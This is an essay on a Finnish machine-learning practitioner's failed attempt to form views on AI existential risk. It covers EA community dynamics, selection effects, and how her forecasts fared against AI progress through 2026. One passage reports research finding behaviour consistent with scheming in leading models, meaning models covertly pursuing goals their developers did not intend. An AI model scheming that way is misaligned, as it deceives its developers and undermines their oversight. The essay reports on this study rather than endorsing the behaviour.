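NinaR, who set out the four-step case for AI risk, created a Forum account just to reply to Hyvärinen. NinaR estimated a probability of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, provided that no other existential catastrophe happens first. This is much higher than Hyvärinen's estimate.

The estimate is based on the difficulty of judging a program's outputs and of covering all its inputs, which safety researchers call the outer and inner alignment problems. Outputs are especially hard to judge if the standard includes human values, as in NinaR's example of a plan that must reduce carbon emissions without doing anything that people find morally wrong. NinaR compared the difficulty with inputs to checking whether two curves closely match when they can only be compared at certain points. A few points are enough if the curves are smooth, but curves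 full of peaks and dips may agree at every tested point and differ wildly in between.

None of this refers to what an AI wants or believes, or depends on AGI, so Hyvärinen could have accepted it without giving up her 1%. But it isn't enough to support the 10% either, because it explains why powerful systems will sometimes fail, and the figure also depends on how often such failures would be beyond repair. NinaR considered harm short of an existential catastrophe much more likely, and thought that nuclear war and engineered disease were also very important and easier to do something about. NinaR still acted as if the risk from AI were higher than 10%, out of respect for the many intelligent people who thought it was.

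### Her intuitions and the AI of 2026

Some of Hyvärinen's views were about where AI was heading, and these can now be compared with four years of progress. A commenter named Caleb had told her that GPT-3 strongly supported his sense that AI would one day be much smarter than people. Mocking his own reasoning, he guessed that an AI capable of competent AI research might arrive in about 20 years. GPT-3 fascinated Hyvärinen too, but mainly because it showed how much statistics could capture about language. She did not see it as a direct step toward an AI that automates science, because she suspected that the available training data did not capture what it takes to do science well. She added that she should probably think more about what the difference was.

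This prediction has fared badly. OpenAI built its first "reasoning" models, which spend extra computation on a problem before answering, on top of GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a geometry problem on which nobody had improved on Paul Erdős's approach since 1946. The mathematician Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", as quoted in feifan's *The case for AI safety*. OpenAI has also announced new results on long-standing open problems in cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Not long before, the company had made much more modest claims about GPT-5's contributions to science, describing early help under expert supervision and warning that the model sometimes produced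 plausible but false proofs.

AI has also taken over part of AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, cites METR's estimates of the task length at which models have a 50% success rate. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Clark also describes people increasingly using AI to write tests and check code, and concludes that AI can now automate a major part of AI research.

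AI agents do worse at open-ended research, where success is harder to check than in a typical test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies, in each of which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

These failures are only weak evidence for Hyvärinen's suspicion that the available data do not teach a model how to do science well, since they come from only two papers and the length of tasks that models can complete has grown so quickly. The successes have not refuted her claim that a fixed collection of text is insufficient, because developers now also train models on images and by trial and error, and let them run programs and see the results. This is fairly close to what she suggested in her last reply to Barten.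 Although she seems to have been wrong about where language models would lead, she may have been right that they would need more than text to get there.

Her view that deep learning alone will not produce AGI remains disputed. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers consider the big companies' language models a dead end and want new designs. Whether she is right also depends on what counts as AGI and what "alone" rules out. But a 1% chance over a whole century is hard to defend now. Progress would have to stop almost where it is, and people at the companies expect it to continue. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

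Hyvärinen also wrote that GPT-3 could not purposely lie to her, because it did not know what was true or false. She was reminding herself not to treat a program as a person. The behaviour of newer models cannot show that she was wrong about GPT-3, but her reminder is no longer safe as a general rule. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI looked for scheming, their term for a model hiding that it is pursuing something other than what its developers intend. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in leading models from several companies. These were controlled tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and the results do not prove intent. Still, these cases differ from that of the robot hand, which succeeded only because people misjudged the images.

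The same tests give her some support against the online course. The course was right that a capable system can work out what people mean, and today's language models usually do. But understanding instructions is not enough to make a model safe if it can still secretly work against them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has tested the course's claim on the kind of system it was about, and her 99% and 80% remain guesses.

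### What she has said since

At the end of the post, Hyvärinen said she wanted to find out how people calculate the probabilities of existential risks, read Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, and write a short introduction to AI safety in Finnish. She told a commenter that it would be nice to have at least one coherent Finnish text on the subject by a technical person rather than "an astronomer or a paleontologist".

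In a later comment, Hyvärinen asked where she could find the best current AI forecasts and estimates of "P(AI doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. She had searched in various places and still had "no idea" what they were. In another comment, on a post that recommended the writings of "Eliezer, Paul, Nate, and John", she suggested using full names if the post's authors wanted new people to read those writers. One of the authors then added the names and links.

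Most of Hyvärinen's other popular posts are about the EA movement, including its local groups and its members' feelings. On her Forum profile, she describes herself as "confused about AI safety", but the profile is undated and she may have written this years ago.

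## Why could she and her friends not find where they disagreed?

Hyvärinen spent a long time reading what her friends recommended before she thought to ask what they had read before they came to believe in AI risk. Most said they had always known AI was important and interesting, and had started reading about it for that reason. So most of them had no text that had changed their minds, which was what she had been looking for.

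### How other people came to believe

One commenter on *How I failed to form views on AI safety* had learned about alignment from Rob Miles's videos on the YouTube channel Computerphile. The commenter suspected that Hyvärinen's friends were unusual, and guessed that they were very smart people who had come up with the arguments themselves. Hyvärinen said the explanation was simpler. Her friends had already thought AI might influence a lot of things and hoped it would change them for the better. When they heard that people were seriously working on this, they got on board quickly and wanted to read more.

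She wondered whether the case was easier to accept for people who had not worked with AI first, although learning practical AI later did not seem to put anyone off. When she signed up for AGISF, she asked for a discussion group with at least one person from industry. She didn't get one, and judging by the introductions on the course's Slack, few of the hundreds of participants had that background. So she looked there for people who had worked in machine learning before they got into AI safety, and asked what had originally convinced them.

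She wrote to five people and four answered. Three had become interested in machine learning before AI safety. They had heard about AI safety from 80,000 Hours or from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, but all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. This surprised her, since the book had made her take AI risk less seriously. She left out the fourth, who had become interested in AI safety first. That person later commented that they had also read the book and thought well of it.

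Three people are enough to show that the book can convince readers with a background in machine learning. They can't show how often it does, because Hyvärinen asked only people who had joined a course on AI safety, and someone who had read the book and dismissed it probably wouldn't have joined. She herself called the sample "very anecdotal".

### Explanations that did not fit

Hyvärinen felt unable to work out what her friends were thinking, even when they had studied the same subjects as her. This bothered her more than disagreement would have, because without knowing what they believed, she couldn't tell whether she disagreed. When everyone else had seemed to behave irrationally in the past, it had mostly turned out that they were experiencing something she wasn't, or the other way round. She suspected something similar here and listed possible explanations, but thought nearly all of them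 were wrong.

One possible explanation was that she could not get motivated by anything as abstract as human extinction. But she thought she was, if anything, very inclined to get emotional about abstract things. Her donations to global health did not feel concrete to her either. When she looked at them, she might think that the number had a nice colour, but not about how many children they had saved. Saving the world, however, sounded very motivating. She admitted that she didn't go about her day feeling that everyone might die this century, but neither did some of the people she knew who were convinced of the risk.

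Her mathematical ability did not explain it either, since she could name 15 people she knew who were certainly more talented at mathematics than she was, and only one of them was interested in AI safety. She took more seriously the idea that her job had narrowed her thinking, but she felt she could model what Bostrom thought, which was nothing like her job. She had difficulty with cases that fell between her daily work and his futuristic scenarios. In those cases, she had no idea how other people knew which assumptions still held.

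Caleb, the commenter who was impressed by GPT-3, thought much of the disagreement might come from different priors. A prior is how likely someone thinks a claim is before they consider a piece of evidence. Two readers with different priors can agree about how strong a book's arguments are and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose both think the book triples the odds that AI is a serious danger. A reader who started at 30% ends up at about 56%, while one who started at 1% ends up at about 3%. Each may then suspect the other has missed something in the book.

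Caleb had accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* almost at once. Since then, the more he learned about AI safety, the less he felt that he had principled views of his own, and he mostly went by the average opinion of EA members he respected. He suggested that he might believe in the power of intelligence because he had spent much of his childhood trying to prove that he was smart, or because it was true, and he wasn't sure he could tell which. Hyvärinen recognised this in herself. Her own caution probably came from her job, where she had to estimate whether current technology could solve a client's problem, and it was better to promise too little than too much. She had also once had to explain to people that AI would not solve every problem.

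rachelAF, a commenter with an academic background in machine learning, went further. She suspected that Hyvärinen found the argument hard to understand because no definitive argument existed, "just a collection of fuzzy arguments and intuitions". Many people share the intuitions and become convinced, and the rest hear about them and are left cold. If this is right, Hyvärinen was looking for something that wasn't there. A crux is a single point that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it, and a belief that rests on many weak considerations may not have one.

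Hyvärinen offered two other explanations. She wondered whether the texts worked best on people who were optimistic about technology and had once assumed that alignment would be easy. She had never assumed that, so the texts were arguments against a view she did not hold. She also thought the crux might be her attitude to uncertainty, since AI safety enthusiasts often say that people who want to do the most good must take risks. A commenter had independently guessed that she was uncomfortable with uncertainty and preferred well-defined problems, and she agreed about the discomfort. That discomfort could explain why she would not commit herself to a cause she was unsure about, but not why she thought the danger less likely than her friends did.

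### Who stays to argue

Caleb worried that if his explanation was right and priors decide who accepts speculative arguments, EA might fill up with people who find its current speculations intuitive. People who had different intuitions but could not explain them would have little to say in their own defence, even if they were right. Another commenter knew people who badly wanted to do good but had turned away from EA because they disagreed with one of its common beliefs. In her first years in the club, Hyvärinen got most of her information from monthly meetups and did not know how many leading EA figures took AI risk seriously. If she had known, she wrote, she might have hastily concluded that EA was not for her.

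Selection can also affect which arguments exist. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, points out that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. People who find the idea absurd usually do something else. Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader may find that its defenders have an answer to everything, which is little evidence about whether Christianity is true. Sempere still considered the risk important and put the chance of doom at around 10%, but was arguing against people who thought it close to certain.

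Sempere had also heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has their own peculiar reasons for rejecting AI risk, so enthusiasts could convince each one, but only by talking to them individually. In such a conversation, one person raises objections, the enthusiast gives replies that a whole community has prepared, and nobody weighs all the newcomers' objections together.

The objections vary a lot. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, reports interviews with 22 EA members who thought that AI could not plausibly cause extinction or that EA overrated the problem. Some thought that current methods lacked an essential ingredient that nobody had identified. Others thought that AGI would first require progress in neuroscience, that the world was too chaotic for a highly intelligent system to gain great power, or that a machine without a body could not do much harm. A translator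 had heard for decades that machines were about to take over translation, but still had to correct their mistakes.

About 40% of these people had spent at least 100 hours on AI safety, so ignorance cannot fully explain their doubts. But Trötzmüller, who had studied the subject for about 150 hours and believed the risk was substantial, found only a few of their arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change position. Because the interviewees were recruited as sceptics, the interviews cannot show how common such doubts are in EA.

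A commenter on Sempere's post found the argument from selection weak, saying that EA members search for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the debate has gone on so long that few important arguments can still be missing. In the commenter's view, an imbalance of effort matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, and anyone can examine the existing arguments directly. The commenter added that social pressure probably distorts judgement more outside EA, where the idea of AI killing everyone just sounds weird.

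This is a good answer for readers who can judge the arguments. It is less helpful if rachelAF is right, because people have to rely on intuition to judge a fuzzy argument, and most people with opposing intuitions have stopped taking part in the discussion.

### The "AI safety compatible" mode

Hyvärinen stayed, but she gradually stopped saying what she thought. The course stressed her, and she mostly listened in the first meetings, then began to talk more. Her friends in EA Finland also became more encouraging, telling her less often to read something and more often to write down her thoughts because others might find them interesting. Talking about AI safety still made her anxious, even though the course seemed to be working, and after each meeting she felt relieved that the others "didn't notice anything".

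The relief made her realise she was hiding something. She had been in what she calls a "me but AI safety compatible" mode. She used the right slang, referred to things she had read and easily compared machine learning with human and animal learning. She was relaxed about what future systems might be able to do, and described AI safety as something "we" should work on. She even seemed like someone who enjoyed Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which is popular in the field. She could plausibly have had all these traits, and she thought people in AI safety would like her more if she did.

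She still picked up useful information this way, but she struggled to connect it to what she actually thought. While she was in the mode, she found it hard to get at her own intuitions, so she didn't raise them, and her friends could neither answer them nor find where she disagreed. If someone made a good point, she updated only the persona's opinions. She headed this part of the post "The inner misalignment was inside you all along", a joke about AI systems that behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. But she did not plan to give up the mode entirely, because she thought enthusiasts might not want to deal with her uncertainty all the time and that she would have fewer conversations to learn from without it.

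Her friends may have been holding back too. Hyvärinen guessed that some were afraid to show uncertainty because it was so hard to convince anyone. She avoided asking too many critical questions in case she insulted them. She almost never felt that they treated her concerns as information. They seemed to her to be working out only whether she was worth persuading, although she thought this impression was probably unfair to most of them.

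Oliver Sourbut, who had led a discussion group in the most recent run of the course, wrote in the comments that he deliberately encouraged scepticism. He said that many of the arguments are speculative or use ill-defined terms, and that the field will fail if its founders' opinions shape everyone else's too much. He thought his group had engaged honestly.

Hyvärinen answered that everyone she had talked to about AI safety was in favour of critical thinking, including the leader of her group. But there was little time for it, because five people had to discuss five texts in 90 minutes, which left each person less than four minutes per text. She was more worried that a group leader cannot tell real scepticism from a performance. She had sensed that participants were expected to think critically and independently, and then probably reach the same conclusions as everyone else in the field. Someone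 who wants to meet this expectation will raise a few good objections, and will look just like someone who is really confused.

Hyvärinen had seen something similar as a first-year mathematics student. Her professor had noticed that students who understood nothing asked no questions, because they did not know enough to ask a good one. So he announced that "I did not understand anything" counted as a valid question. This helped somewhat, but she still often kept quiet.

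Sourbut called expecting people to reach similar conclusions a "terrible terrible failure mode". He thought it was excusable in undergraduate mathematics, where the professor is almost always right, but not in a field with so few established results. Hyvärinen replied that her teachers had tried to discourage it even there. One told the class that anyone who finished a proof without using all the assumptions had either made a mistake or discovered something very important. Hyvärinen wanted to encourage the same attitude in EA but knew it was difficult. When children she taught to program asked whether a program was finished, she would ask what they thought, and they usually suspected a trick.

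### What each answer would cost her

The day after the debate at the career club, Hyvärinen texted her friend that she still felt weird. The feeling was closer to "I wish you knew I'm scared" than to ordinary disagreement, but she didn't know what she was scared of.

People who believe in AI risk sometimes suspect sceptics of motivated reasoning, or choosing a conclusion first and then finding reasons for it. Hyvärinen agreed that she had motives, but most of them favoured believing. AI safety would have given her an enormously important problem that few people worked on, along with funding and a friendly community. The field needed people quickly, and she already had a master's degree in the subject and five years of experience. People she admired worked on it. She thought she would have been better off emotionally if she could have pressed a button that convinced her of AI risk on a deep,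 rational level.

If she had accepted the case for AI risk, she would have had to conclude that almost everyone she worked with, and everyone who had taught her about AI, was wrong. Most of her friends outside EA would probably not have taken her seriously. But she expected the practical consequences to be manageable. She would have tried to change jobs or, failing that, moved her volunteering to AI safety.

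The opposite conclusion scared her more. If AI risk was not a priority, EA had made a huge mistake, which was getting worse as AI safety grew. Then something had to be wrong with the way the movement made decisions, and she would have to question its other causes too. Every time she met another member, she would have to choose between hiding her opinion and perhaps losing the chance to work with them. She might even leave EA, which she really liked.

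While she stayed undecided, she did not have to face either outcome. In her post's summary, she writes that she feared concluding that AI risk did not matter, "so I didn't really want to make up my mind". This explains why more reading did not help, since she had reason to fear any text that might have settled the question.

Hyvärinen may have overestimated how much she would lose by not believing in AI risk. The people Trötzmüller interviewed had come to doubt it, as she was afraid of doing, and still considered themselves part of EA. About a third of them spent more than five hours a week on it. A movement can also be wrong about one cause without its whole method being worthless. She knew that EA could not have got every detail right, but AI risk seemed to her too big to count as a detail.

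Hyvärinen finally asked her friends in EA whether they would still be her friends if she stopped trying to find out and treated AI safety as unimportant by default. They talked for a few hours, and the friends said yes. They would also still want her in the group, at least unless she started actively working against AI safety. They wouldn't be very surprised either, because they thought many people had fuzzy opinions. She had believed that they would accept any view as long as she could explain it, but she concluded that this demand for a coherent opinion came mostly from herself.

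### Whether she needed a view at all

Geoffrey Irving, who works on AGI safety, read the post and advised her to work on something else. He said that EA had plenty of other important problems and that she did not need to settle this one first. An organiser could tell people that she had thought about it a fair amount without reaching a satisfactory conclusion. She could add that "a senior AGI safety person" had given her permission not to have a view. She thanked him and said she might use this if she ever needed the opinion of "the EA community", but she wasn't ready to give up. Irving thought that was reasonable, and added that if she felt less bad about perhaps never having a view, she would be more likely to reach the right one.

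A first-time commenter called DaneelO thought the remark about permission sounded cultish, and asked why anyone would need permission from someone senior to think or feel something. Irving explained that he had meant it as a joke Hyvärinen could use on people who asked why she wasn't deferring to others, and agreed that it read badly. The joke was easy to miss because she had just described years of worrying about what EA members would think of her doubts.

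Another commenter wanted Hyvärinen to continue because she had examined the arguments more rigorously than anyone else the commenter had read. The commenter thought she might find unstated assumptions in the field or actual flaws in its case, and that either would be valuable. A commenter named Linch thought Irving's advice was probably best for her and for the world, but was a little sad about it. Linch remembered an earlier EA in which people argued viciously about which causes mattered, though perhaps too nostalgically. Irving answered that she had already put in a lot of effort and that past some point nobody should regret the end of an argument, and he jokingly offered to argue viciously for that claim if Linch wanted.

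Irving's advice was kind, and Hyvärinen had no obligation to give up her peace of mind for the field. But if every unconvinced person with technical knowledge followed his advice, the selection effect that Sempere describes would get worse.

Nanda had struggled with the same demand as someone who wanted to join the field. He had thought he must work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best, and that it was shameful to rely on smarter people. He got past this by taking a year out to try the work in three research internships. He then accepted a job at Anthropic while still confused about a lot. He now thinks that whether AGI is an existential risk is a harder question than most doctoral theses answer, and those take years. He writes that people can act without an answer, and that those who mainly build communities don't need their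 own views on hard technical questions.

By that standard, Hyvärinen could have stopped worrying in 2021. But deferring to others would have been harder for her than for Nanda, because the experts she trusted disagreed. Her professors had taught her that the real dangers lay elsewhere, while the EA researchers she found credible thought AI might end humanity. To choose between them, she would have needed to understand some of the issue herself, which deferring is supposed to make unnecessary.

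Nanda also describes how he finds out what researchers believe. He asks them how exactly their work reduces the risk, repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong. He also looks for the claims that would change their minds about what to work on. Hyvärinen ended her post with a similar plan. She wanted to find someone who would explain their own beliefs, tolerate her messy views and help her notice when she slipped into the "AI safety compatible" mode, and she invited any reader to message her. Otto Barten's request for three probabilities worked similarly, because they could both see from her numbers where they disagreed.
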